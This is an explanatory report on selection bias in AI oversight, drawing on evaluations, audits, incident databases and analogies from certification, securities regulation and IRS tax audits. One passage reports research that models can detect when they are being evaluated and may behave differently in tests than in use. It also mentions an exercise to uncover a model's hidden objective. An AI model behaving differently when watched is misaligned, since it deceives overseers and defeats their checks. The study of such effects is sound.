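# Selection bias in AI oversight: how the systems that are examined differ from those that are not

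## Which AI systems does oversight examine, and which does it miss?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking the behaviour of AI systems and of the organisations that build and run them, so that people can correct failures and prevent later ones. Governments, AI developers, businesses that use AI, independent researchers and journalists each do part of this work, and each has only partial information. A government institute tests only some models, a company logs only some of its uses of AI, and an accident database contains only reported accidents. People then treat the findings as evidence about AI in general, which is safe only if the unexamined systems resemble the examined ones.

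The population of a safety claim is every system, use or firm that the claim is about. Coverage is the share of that population that a given form of oversight examines, and the unobserved remainder is the rest. For example, the claim that AI coding tools rarely leak passwords is about every such tool in use, including those on hobbyists' laptops, so coverage may be small even when many tools have been tested.

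Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight operates at the level of management and policy, or after the event, and requires at minimum the ability to detect failures. Their definition of oversight also includes attacking a model before deployment to find its weaknesses.

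### Four forms of oversight

In evaluations before release, testers give a model tasks in a controlled setting and record what it does. Developers test their own models, and some governments test them too. The United States does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model is capable of but teaches them less about the product that customers later use with its safeguards on.

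Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated over 30 leading models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and shared the results mainly with government and the companies concerned. It also warns that it cannot publish all of its tests and that they are not "government safety certificates".

Testers can examine only the systems they can access. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both firms to keep the new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. By 11 October the White House had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*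 (2026). A US official described the original request as standing policy for every new frontier model, so the gap in British coverage fell only on the newest American models, regardless of how safe each one looked. Outsiders also had little means of checking what the American tests covered, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

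*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps who holds the information relevant to monitoring an AI system once it is in operation: the hosts that make a model available (cloud companies or the developers themselves), the firms that build applications on it, the users, and the people affected by its outputs. None of these groups has all the information. For instance, a job applicant rejected by an AI screening tool experiences the harm directly but may not know that AI was involved.

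*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest account of the state of monitoring. It draws on CAISI's review of 87 papers and on three workshops CAISI held in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, outside experts and a large consortium. The report groups this material into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has on people. It concludes that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage.

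Many of the participants' comments concerned systems that nobody can see. Employees who have an approved AI tool at work may still ask some questions through a personal account. A developer does not know how its model is being used unless the business that deployed it monitors that use and reports back. One participant called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Another remark was that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer are mainly unhappy. A firm that relied on such a survey would overestimate how often its product fails. Participants did not settle who should do the monitoring.

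This is good evidence of the gaps that practitioners notice, but it does not measure how large those gaps are, because Rao and colleagues collected opinions and passages from the literature and did not count deployments. The material also dates from the first half of 2025, which is old for this technology.

Audits look at a firm as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with the relevant standards. The experts would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, governance records and AI systems that the company uses only internally. But most outside assessments now rely on public information and public products, and a developer that grants more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication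 of the assessment. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

An audit finding that was accurate when it was made may also become misleading within days or weeks, because the company has changed the model, the software around it or the way people use it. The company is then in effect unexamined again, although it is still listed as audited.

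An incident report begins when somebody notices a harm, connects it with AI, and tells a company, a regulator, a court or a journalist. Several public databases collect such cases, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database, and each has its own criteria for what counts. In 2024 Stein and Dunlop described AI incident reporting as purely voluntary. The US government has since moved towards mandatory reporting. According to The Straits Times, a new federal task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

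Incident reports can cover systems that no one has tested, but a failure has to be conspicuous to be included. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes incident databases as preferentially capturing high-visibility events. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) acknowledges the same skew in its dataset of publicly reported AI failures, where cases from court documents and regulatory filings are severe by definition and consumer uses are underrepresented compared with financial and legal ones.

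Nobody seems to have measured oversight coverage for AI as a whole, but there is a partial answer for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and it found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents. Nearly all of the 30 run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Someone who tested those three families could report almost complete coverage of the underlying models, even though most of the agents built on them had no published agent-specific evaluation. A coverage figure therefore means little unless it is clear which population it refers to, such as models or the products built on them.

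Missing documents in the index do not prove that an agent went untested, because a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The index is also selective, because Staufer and colleagues included only agents that were publicly available and had a large audience or a prominent developer. It therefore omits limited early releases and products that companies use only internally.

### Three ways to miss a problem

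An AI system can cause harm without appearing in any overseer's findings because no one examined it. Examples include tools that employees use through personal accounts, models downloaded to private machines, and products that the law exempts from scrutiny. In principle, wider coverage would fix this.

In other cases someone examines the system but misses the problem. The detection rate is the share of real problems that an examination finds in the cases it examines. If an auditor finds problems in six systems using a method that catches three in four, then about eight of the examined systems had problems, and the auditor wrongly passed about two. The rate can depend heavily on what the examiner is allowed to inspect. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Access to some of the model's training data mattered a great deal,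 and the team without it failed.

Manheim and Homewood argue that checking a system's logs (the records it keeps of its own activity) for past errors works only if the reviewer can work out what happened. A second reviewer can back up a careless one, they say, but further review does not help when the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a given kind of failure.

Finally, people and systems may change their behaviour because they are being examined or expect to be, which is called an observation effect. A company may tidy up before auditors arrive, and its employees may take more care when they know someone is reading the logs. The AI system itself may also react. Researchers have found models that can detect when they are under evaluation, which Rao and colleagues say raises the suspicion that these models operate differently in tests and in use. That finding supports only a suspicion,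 because a model could detect a test without behaving differently in it. If the effect is real, even full coverage by a skilled examiner would give an accurate description of how the system behaves under examination but a poor one of how it behaves otherwise.

Any of these failures can leave a clean record. An overseer who has only that record cannot tell which failure occurred, or whether the system is safe and none did.

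### Missing at random and missing for a reason

Evidence about AI systems can be accurate even when many systems go unexamined. Opinion polls leave out nearly everybody and can still come close, because pollsters choose whom to call at random. Selection bias is the error that arises when being examined correlates with the thing being measured, as when systems go unexamined for reasons related to their safety.

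Suppose businesses in a city run 100 deployments of an AI system, and an overseer monitors 60 of them. To exclude the other failures, suppose also that the overseer finds every harmful deployment among the 60 and that monitoring changes nobody's behaviour. The overseer finds six, a rate of 10 per cent. This result could arise in three different kinds of city.

| | Harmful among the 60 monitored | Harmful among the 40 unmonitored | Harmful among all 100 |
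|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 6 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 10 |
| Remainder more harmful | 6 (10%) | 12 (30%) | 18 |
| Remainder less harmful | 6 (10%) | 1 (2.5%) | 7 |

If the overseer chose the 60 monitored deployments at random, we would expect the other 40 to be about as harmful on average, allowing for chance. The 40 might be more harmful if careless businesses are also the ones that never set up monitoring. They might be less harmful if the overseer first monitored the deployments that looked dangerous. The monitoring data are identical in all three rows, so studying those 60 deployments can't show which row describes the overseer's city. The overseer needs other evidence, such as how the 60 came to be monitored or what an examination of some of the 40 finds.

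Statisticians call data missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to anything of interest, as when a lottery decides which systems are examined. They call data missing at random when the gaps depend only on facts the overseer has on record, which makes it possible to correct for them. Suppose 40 of the 100 deployments are in shops and 60 in clinics. The overseer monitors all 40 shops and finds two harmful deployments, then monitors 20 clinics and finds four. Simple pooling again gives six in 60, or 10 per cent, but the rate in the monitored clinics is 20 per cent, and all 40 unmonitored deployments are in clinics. If the monitored clinics are typical, the best estimate is 12 harmful deployments across all 60 clinics and 14 across the city.

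The correction fails when data are missing not at random, meaning that the gaps still depend on safety after the overseer has accounted for every recorded fact. Perhaps the 40 other clinics refused monitoring because they already knew of trouble. The records identify them as clinics but do not include their reasons for refusing. Much of what the workshop participants described to Rao and colleagues could easily be missing not at random too. People may take work to a personal account precisely because the task would not be allowed on the approved one, though nobody in the workshops offered figures on that.

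Logging more conversations, even millions of them as AI companies can, reduces random sampling error but does not correct selection bias. If the second city were a thousand times larger, with 100,000 deployments and 60,000 of them monitored, the usual 95 per cent margin around the observed rate would shrink from about 8 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. The observed rate would still be 10 per cent and the true rate 18 per cent. That 8-point gap is the 40 per cent of deployments that nobody monitors multiplied by the 20-point difference between the two groups, so it does not depend on the number of deployments. An overseer who drew 600 of the 100,000 at random, and could examine every one drawn, would typically get within about 3 points of the true rate.

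## What decides whether a system is examined, and how does that bias the evidence?

Few overseers choose their cases at random. A regulator may follow up a tip, a company may apply for a certificate, or a law may exempt firms below a certain size from reporting. If an overseer examines a larger share of the harmful cases than of the harmless ones, the examined cases will look worse than the rest. If it examines a smaller share, they will look better. In the city where the unmonitored deployments were more harmful, the overseer monitored 6 of the 18 harmful deployments (33 per cent) but 54 of the 82 harmless ones (66 per cent). Harmful deployments therefore made up a smaller share of the monitoring data than of all deployments in the city.

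Harm is more common among examined cases than among unexamined ones exactly when the overseer examines harmful cases at a higher rate than harmless ones. Edelman (2009) proved this for certificates awarded to websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, and the proof works for any kind of selection. Suppose an overseer examines *a* harmful cases and leaves *b* unexamined, and examines *c* harmless cases and leaves *d* unexamined. Harm is more common among the examined cases if *a*/(*a*+*c*) > *b*/(*b*+*d*), and the overseer examines harmful cases at the higher rate if *a*/(*a*+*b*) > *c*/(*c*+*d*). Both inequalities simplify to *ad* > *bc*.

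An overseer does not know *b* or *d*, so it cannot check the inequality directly. But how cases came to be examined often suggests which side is larger.

### Targeting by suspected risk

An overseer with limited staff will usually start with the cases that look dangerous, as tax agencies do when they pick returns to audit. If the overseer's suspicions are better than chance, these risk-targeted audits will cover cases that are worse, on average, than the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployments are harmful, and an overseer audits the 100 with the highest risk scores and finds 30 harmful ones. The rate is 30 per cent among the audited deployments and about 2 per cent among the other 900. Applying the audited rate to all 1,000 would give an estimate of 300 harmful deployments instead of 50.

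It is reasonable for the overseer to target audits, since the purpose is to find as many problems as possible per audit, but the results should not be read as an estimate of how common problems are. Trends can also mislead. If the overseer improves the risk score, the next round of audits will find more harmful deployments even though the population has not changed, and an outsider might conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

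A bad risk score can reverse the direction of the bias. Overseers often build scores from past findings, which cover only the kinds of problem that earlier examiners looked for. Deployments that cause a new kind of harm then get low scores, so nobody audits them and no finding raises their scores. Operators who know what goes into the score may also learn to keep theirs low. If only 3 of the 100 audited deployments were harmful, compared with 5 per cent of the rest, the audits would make the population look safer than it is.

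### Volunteering

Firms that volunteer for examination can be better or worse than those that don't. A firm that expects to pass has little to lose by applying. A firm with a bad record may have more to gain from a certificate, and it will also pass if the examiner checks very little. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer disproportionately attracts bad risks, as when bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones.

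Edelman tested for adverse selection among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. Consumers could not easily tell which sites were safe, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to scan them for spyware. In a sample of the most popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 13,148 of about 528,000 without one (2.5 per cent). Untrustworthy sites were also more likely to hold a seal than trustworthy ones, at 0.38 per cent against 0.17 per cent.

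One possible explanation is that certified sites tend to be more complex, which gives an automated test more chances to find a problem. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the certified sites still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. SiteAdvisor's tests and TRUSTe's rules also covered different things. A site could send users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 sites may have deserved their certificates under those rules. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

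TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study circulated. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both figures are compatible with Edelman's result, because if applicants start out much worse than the average site, an examiner can reject 12 per cent of them, make the rest improve, and still certify a group that is worse than average. Edelman also found little sign of enforcement after certification. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response.

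TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened over time. None of the 61 sites it had certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. Edelman argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit while consumers were slow to notice. This trend is less certain than the main comparison, because Edelman had no tests from the earlier years and assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

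A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, checked its applicants more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at a rate of 2.5 per cent. Among sites with forms or downloads, however, certified sites were estimated to be untrustworthy more often than others. Neither difference is statistically significant. BBBOnLine probably avoided TRUSTe's problem, but the sample is too small to show that its members were better than average. The thorough checks led to a backlog of applications, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

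The chemical industry is a second case in which volunteers were worse than average. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members agreed to follow six codes containing over 100 management practices and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to verify it, and their trade association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

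King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took each facility's toxic emissions from reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and product type. They then averaged these scores across each firm's facilities to see whether the firm was dirtier or cleaner than its competitors. Firms that were dirtier for their sector were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier sectors. Members then reduced their emissions no faster than non-members. Some statistical models suggested that members were slower, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

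King and Lenox give several reasons why a dirty firm might join. It has more to learn from other members, and after an accident it can say that it was following accepted practice. However, the study's evidence that members were dirtier is stronger than its evidence that the programme attracted dirty firms. Every company in the trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, so some of the 130 member firms in 1990 may have joined the association long before the programme existed. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later. Whatever the reason, members were dirtier than other firms, so any estimate of the whole industry's pollution based on them alone would have been too high.

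The association later changed the programme. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes newer research that found participants were more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. This suggests the programme came to work better, but it does not show whether cleaner firms had begun to join.

Companies that volunteer for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact, appear to be better than average. Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, the standard includes independent verification. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American manufacturing facilities, found that ISO 14001 attracted companies whose environmental performance was already better, and that adopting the standard led to further improvement. An overseer who looked only at certified facilities would therefore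 underestimate pollution elsewhere, both because cleaner companies applied and because certification made them cleaner still.

The size and significance of these results varied a good deal with the comparison group. In a research report published by the EPA, facilities that performed poorly for their industry were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, yet they outperformed the other plants owned by their firms. They also operated in relatively clean industries. Whether such volunteers count as better or worse than average depends on whether they are compared with their industry, their firm or manufacturing as a whole.

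The strictness of the examination plausibly explains the difference between the programmes. When passing requires little more than a form and a fee, good and bad firms can get a certificate about equally easily, and the bad ones may have more to gain from it. When the examiner is strict, a bad firm must fix its problems or risk failing. But the evidence doesn't prove this explanation, because the few programmes compared also differed in industry, period and measure of performance. Anyone who relies on AI developers' voluntary testing faces the same uncertainty and needs to know how hard the tests were to pass.

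### Ease of detection

Some problems are reported only because they are easy to notice. Suppose that AI systems cause 10 severe failures and 90 mild ones, and that people report 80 per cent of the severe failures but only 10 per cent of the mild ones. The database would then contain 8 severe and 9 mild failures, so nearly half of the recorded failures would be severe, compared with only 2 of the 83 unrecorded ones. Someone who relied on the database would think that failures are much rarer and typically much more severe than they are.

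When the worst harms are the hardest to notice, recorded failures instead tend to be milder than unrecorded ones. A harm may develop slowly, or spread so thinly over many people that no individual complains. A job applicant who does not know that AI was involved in their rejection cannot report the system, however unfair the decision.

Uneven examination also distorts comparisons between organisations. Suppose two companies have AI assistants that each make 20 harmful errors a month. One company reviews its logs and finds 15, while the other waits for complaints and hears of 2. The company that reviews its logs looks more than seven times as dangerous. If a regulator examined it more closely because of those figures, the gap in recorded errors would grow.

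King and Lenox worried about this in their own data, because companies reported their own emissions. Responsible Care members may have reported more carefully or accurately than other firms, and so looked dirtier in comparison than they were. To limit the problem, King and Lenox counted only chemicals that had been on the reporting list throughout the period, but they accept that it may still have affected their finding about who joined. The TRUSTe result is less vulnerable to this problem because SiteAdvisor tested the websites itself instead of relying on what they disclosed.

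### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers often exempt small or low-risk cases from examination. If the exemptions closely follow the level of hazard, the unexamined cases will be safer than the examined ones. For example, a city might inspect restaurant kitchens but not shops that sell only sealed packets, where the food is safer. It would then be no reason for alarm that the city had never inspected most of its food businesses.

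Exempting small firms can be sensible even if they are no safer. Suppose ten large firms employ 1,000 people each and injure 1 per cent of them a year, while 100 small firms employ 20 people each and injure 2 per cent. The large firms account for 100 injuries and the small ones for 40, so a regulator who covers only the large firms still covers most of the harm. The large firms cause more injuries because they have more exposure, meaning the amount of use or contact during which harm could occur. But a regulator who assumed that the injury rate was 1 per cent everywhere would estimate 20 injuries a year in the small firms, half the true number.

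The emissions reports that King and Lenox used have a threshold of this kind. Facilities do not have to file them if they have fewer than ten full-time employees or handle only small quantities of the listed chemicals. The reports still cover more than 95 per cent of the chemical industry's production volume, so the remaining facilities could emit much more per tonne of product without adding greatly to total emissions.

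American financial regulation provides evidence on whether exempt firms are safer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires many listed companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands are generally exempt. The main argument for the exemption is cost. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 96 companies and found that larger companies spent more on compliance in total, but smaller ones spent proportionally more. The sample was not designed to be representative.

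The exempt companies appear to keep less accurate accounts on average. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that they had issued more restatements, which are corrections to published financial information, than companies subject to the requirement. The trade publication Compliance Week reported a similar gap in filings for 2007. Among companies that declared their controls sound, those without an audit opinion restated their accounts at a 46 per cent higher rate than those with one. The true gap may be larger, because a company restates its accounts only after someone discovers an error, and exempt companies receive less scrutiny.

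Companies that lose the exemption also provide some evidence about those that still have it. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that in almost every year since 2004, auditors found inadequate controls at 10 per cent or more of the companies receiving their first attestation, including 28.4 per cent in 2021. These companies are not typical of exempt firms, since many have just grown past the limit and may have outgrown their old controls.

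The exemption may still have been justified. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that it saved 5,302 firms $388 million in audit fees, as Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation* reports. They also estimated that about 9.3 per cent of the exempt firms that declared their controls effective were wrong. Lawmakers might reasonably accept that error rate to save the money, but it would be unreasonable to assume that exempt companies' accounts are as reliable as those of audited companies.

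### Deliberate avoidance

A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* found that between 2003 and 2008 some American companies stayed under a $75 million limit to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. They did this by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders.

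Economists have studied the same behaviour in more detail in France. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent staff and share profits with employees, among other duties. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) attributes this mainly to firms choosing not to grow. It estimates from the distribution of firm sizes that the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

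But the firms may have had more employees than they reported. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted the employees from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate because employers must file them for each worker and face heavy fines for errors. They used the tax return's definition of the workforce, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

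They then compared each firm's declared size with the recount for 2002 to 2015. About half of the firms well below the threshold declared too few employees even though they had nothing obvious to gain, so many of the mismatches must have innocent causes. At 50 employees, the share of firms declaring too few jumped to about 70 per cent. The pattern of errors also suggests intent. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on, with each omission bringing the declared size down to 49.

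The false figures affected whether firms followed the law. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25 per cent to 60 per cent as the declared workforce passed 49. There was practically no jump when the full-time equivalent workforce calculated from payroll, which is close to the legal measure, reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that this is because trade unions and employees often have access only to the declared figure. A union that used the public figures to look for large firms without a council would have missed the firms that declared 49.

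Garicano and colleagues maintain that their cost estimate also holds in payroll data, because it rests mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold rather than on the spike. So both accounts could be partly right. The recount is stronger evidence about what happens right at the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as similar firms that did not.

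Avoidance will usually make the examined cases look better than the rest, because those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid examination. The French evidence only partly supports this. Among firms that actually had 50 to 55 employees, those that declared fewer than 50 had lower economic performance but higher financial performance than those that declared honestly. Their managers may have wanted to save on administration or keep control of the company, and neither motive implies that the firms were otherwise harmful. If cost is the main motive, avoiders may be no worse than other firms, or even better. An overseer can also reverse the bias by using independent records to find avoiders and examining them first, as French authorities could do with payroll data.

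### The five processes compared

| Selection process | Expected direction of bias | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting by suspected risk | Examined cases look worse than the rest | A risk score that misses new kinds of harm, or that operators know how to keep low |
| Volunteering | Examined cases look worse if passing is easy, as with TRUSTe, and better if verification is strict, as ISO 14001 suggests | A change in how strict the examination is, or a different comparison group |
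| Ease of detection | Recorded failures look more severe than unrecorded ones, and organisations with good records look worse than those with poor ones | Severe harms that are slow, thinly spread or hard to trace to their source |
| Legal thresholds | Examined cases look worse if the law exempts the least hazardous cases | Exemption by size where small firms have weaker controls, as under Sarbanes-Oxley |
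| Deliberate avoidance | Examined cases look better than the rest | Avoiders who object only to the cost, or an overseer who finds the avoiders and examines them first |

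## What do tax audits show about taxpayers who were not audited?

Few overseers can compare the cases they examine with a representative sample of the rest. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can, because it audits individual tax returns in two ways. For its ordinary audits, called operational audits, it picks returns that look likely to contain errors. For its National Research Program, it picks returns at random and uses the results to estimate how much tax Americans fail to pay. Comparing the results shows how misleading operational audits can be about taxpayers as a whole. But economists have found that the random audits missed a great deal of evasion by the richest taxpayers, so even they did not give an accurate picture of evasion.

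### Targeted and random audits compared

The random sample is stratified: the IRS sorts returns into groups, for example by income and self-employment, and draws at random within each group. It samples some groups much more heavily than others so that it has enough cases from each. For tax year 2015, each audited return represented about 36,000 returns in the most lightly sampled group and about 400 in the most heavily sampled one. The IRS weights each audit by this number, so the 13,742 audits together represent all 145 million returns.

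Researchers from the IRS and the statistics firm Westat compared that year's ordinary and random audits in slides from the Tax Policy Center's *12th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2022).

| Tax year 2015 | Ordinary audits | Random sample (weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in tax owed | $3,315 | $1,217 |
| Returns on which tax went up | 54.9% | 48.3% |
| Returns with no change | 39.8% | 43.4% |
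| Returns on which tax went down | 5.3% | 8.3% |

The IRS's ordinary audits covered only about 0.6 per cent of the 145 million returns, and it picked those returns because it expected to find unpaid tax. If it had assumed that all returns were like the ones it picked, it would have estimated about $480 billion in unpaid tax instead of $176 billion.

The targeting seems to have been better at finding large errors than at finding errors of any size. Ordinary audits raised the tax bill only slightly more often than random ones did. But when a random audit raised someone's tax, the average increase was $2,639, whereas the overall average for ordinary audits implies an increase of at least $6,000. Some of the gap may come from differences in the audits themselves, since ordinary audits range from exchanges of letters to specialist examinations of very wealthy people.

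### What the random audits missed

Random selection makes the examined returns representative, but it does not help examiners detect more of the unreported income on them. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) studied 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0 per cent of their income, counting both what they reported and what the examiners found. The rate was 4 to 5 per cent across most of the income distribution, but only 0.6 per cent among the top 0.01 per cent of earners. This lower rate does not by itself show that the richest Americans were more honest, because the examiners may have missed some of their unreported income.

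Random audits put the unpaid share of the tax owed by the top 0.01 per cent below 0.05 per cent, but ordinary audits contradict this. Between 2007 and 2013, the IRS carried out ordinary audits on about 17 per cent of the group each year and recommended an average of $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2 per cent of the tax the whole group owed. The group cannot have less unpaid tax than some of its members do, so one of the figures must be wrong. Because so few people are this rich, chance in the random draw could explain some of the difference. It is very unlikely to explain all of it unless the ordinary audits caught nearly all of the group's evasion.

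Guyton and colleagues traced much of the undetected evasion to foreign bank accounts. From 2008, the US government took legal action against foreign banks and offered taxpayers who came forward a way to avoid prosecution. The researchers compiled lists of 50,020 people who joined these disclosure programmes and 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Most of the first-time reporters had probably been evading tax on those accounts. The IRS had randomly audited 41 of them before they disclosed but after its examiners had started checking whether people declared their foreign accounts. The examiners flagged a problem with those accounts in fewer than five cases.

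The result was similar for people who later joined the disclosure programmes. Examiners had checked 98 of them for undeclared foreign accounts in random audits, and again flagged fewer than five.

This comparison has its own selection problem. If a random audit had uncovered someone's foreign account, that person would have had to declare it then and would not have appeared on the later lists, so the lists leave out some of the examiners' successes. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample, where examiners hardly ever found an undeclared foreign account at any income level. Yet nearly 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent of earners appeared on the lists, which include only evaders who came forward.

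People who come forward may also differ from those who stay hidden. The first-time reporters disclosed $124 billion, of which 21 per cent belonged to the top 0.01 per cent of earners. Client records leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank gave researchers a sample that did not depend on who chose to come forward. Guyton and colleagues report that Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman used the records to study Scandinavian clients and estimated that the top 0.01 per cent by wealth owned 52 per cent of the money.

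These two shares are not directly comparable, because one is for Americans ranked by income and the other is for Scandinavians ranked by wealth. The leak also came from a single bank, whose clients may have been unusual. But more recent evidence also suggests that the volunteers were less rich than typical owners of offshore wealth. Foreign banks now have to report American clients to the IRS. In those reports for 2015 to 2018, the top 0.01 per cent of earners held about 33 per cent of the wealth in tax havens.

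The random audits also missed evasion inside private businesses. Owners of "pass-through" businesses, such as partnerships and S corporations, pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. The highest earners get about 45 per cent of their income this way, compared with less than 5 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Examiners could check that the profits on an owner's return matched the figure the business had supplied, but they rarely checked whether the business had calculated that figure honestly. They found that owners had under-reported 4.6 per cent of their pass-through income, compared with 36.7 per cent among sole proprietors, whose business accounts the examiners did check.

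The IRS had separately audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004 and found that they had under-reported 19.5 per cent of their net income.

Even the business audits may have missed the most elaborate schemes. Among large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1 per cent of earners, auditors found that only about 5 per cent of income was under-reported. Yet rich owners of large S corporations were later especially likely to disclose a scheme called micro-captive insurance. In this scheme, a business pays premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner also controls, and deducts them from its taxable profits. An internal IRS review concluded that most of the disclosed arrangements were abusive. The disclosures came more than a decade after the audits, so they do not prove that the same companies were cheating in 2003.

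### How much the missing evasion changes the picture

No audit programme measured all of this evasion, so Guyton and colleagues estimated it. In their main scenario, they assumed that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, hid 95 per cent of it and earned a taxable return of 6 per cent, which gives about $60 billion of hidden income a year. They also assumed that pass-through businesses under-reported 20 per cent of their profits, and that the unreported profit was distributed across income groups in the same way as reported profit. They repeated the estimate with more cautious and more aggressive assumptions.

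| | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | Share of the top 1%'s own income that went unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| Cautious assumptions | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Main scenario | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| Aggressive assumptions | 44.2% | 14.9% |

The range is wide because there is little evidence, and more audits of the same kind would not narrow it. In all three scenarios, the top 1 per cent still account for a much larger share of unreported income than they did in the random audits, but total unreported income is only 11 to 29 per cent higher. The random audits were therefore much more misleading about who was evading tax than about how much evasion there was.

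These results reflect the audit procedures used from 2006 to 2013, and better procedures might catch more evasion. They also depend on examiners' judgement of what the law requires. In the top 0.01 per cent, taxpayers dispute more than half of the extra tax that examiners recommend, and some of what the researchers count as evasion may turn out to be legal.

### Why the rich hide evasion better

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by extending a standard economic model from 1972, in which a taxpayer decides how much income to hide. Hiding income saves tax if the IRS never finds out, but if it does, the taxpayer owes the tax plus a penalty. In the extended model, the taxpayer can also pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely, for example by setting up a shell company.

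Suppose that everyone hides 10 per cent of their income, the tax rate is 40 per cent, and the penalty is half the unpaid tax. Getting caught then costs 6 per cent of income: 4 per cent in tax and 2 per cent in penalty. Suppose also that taxpayers can spend $30,000 on concealment to reduce their chance of getting caught from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. This saves them a fifth of the 6 per cent on average, or 1.2 per cent of income, so concealment is worth the money only for people who earn more than $2.5 million. Someone who earns $100,000 would save $1,200, while someone who earns $10 million would save $120,000.

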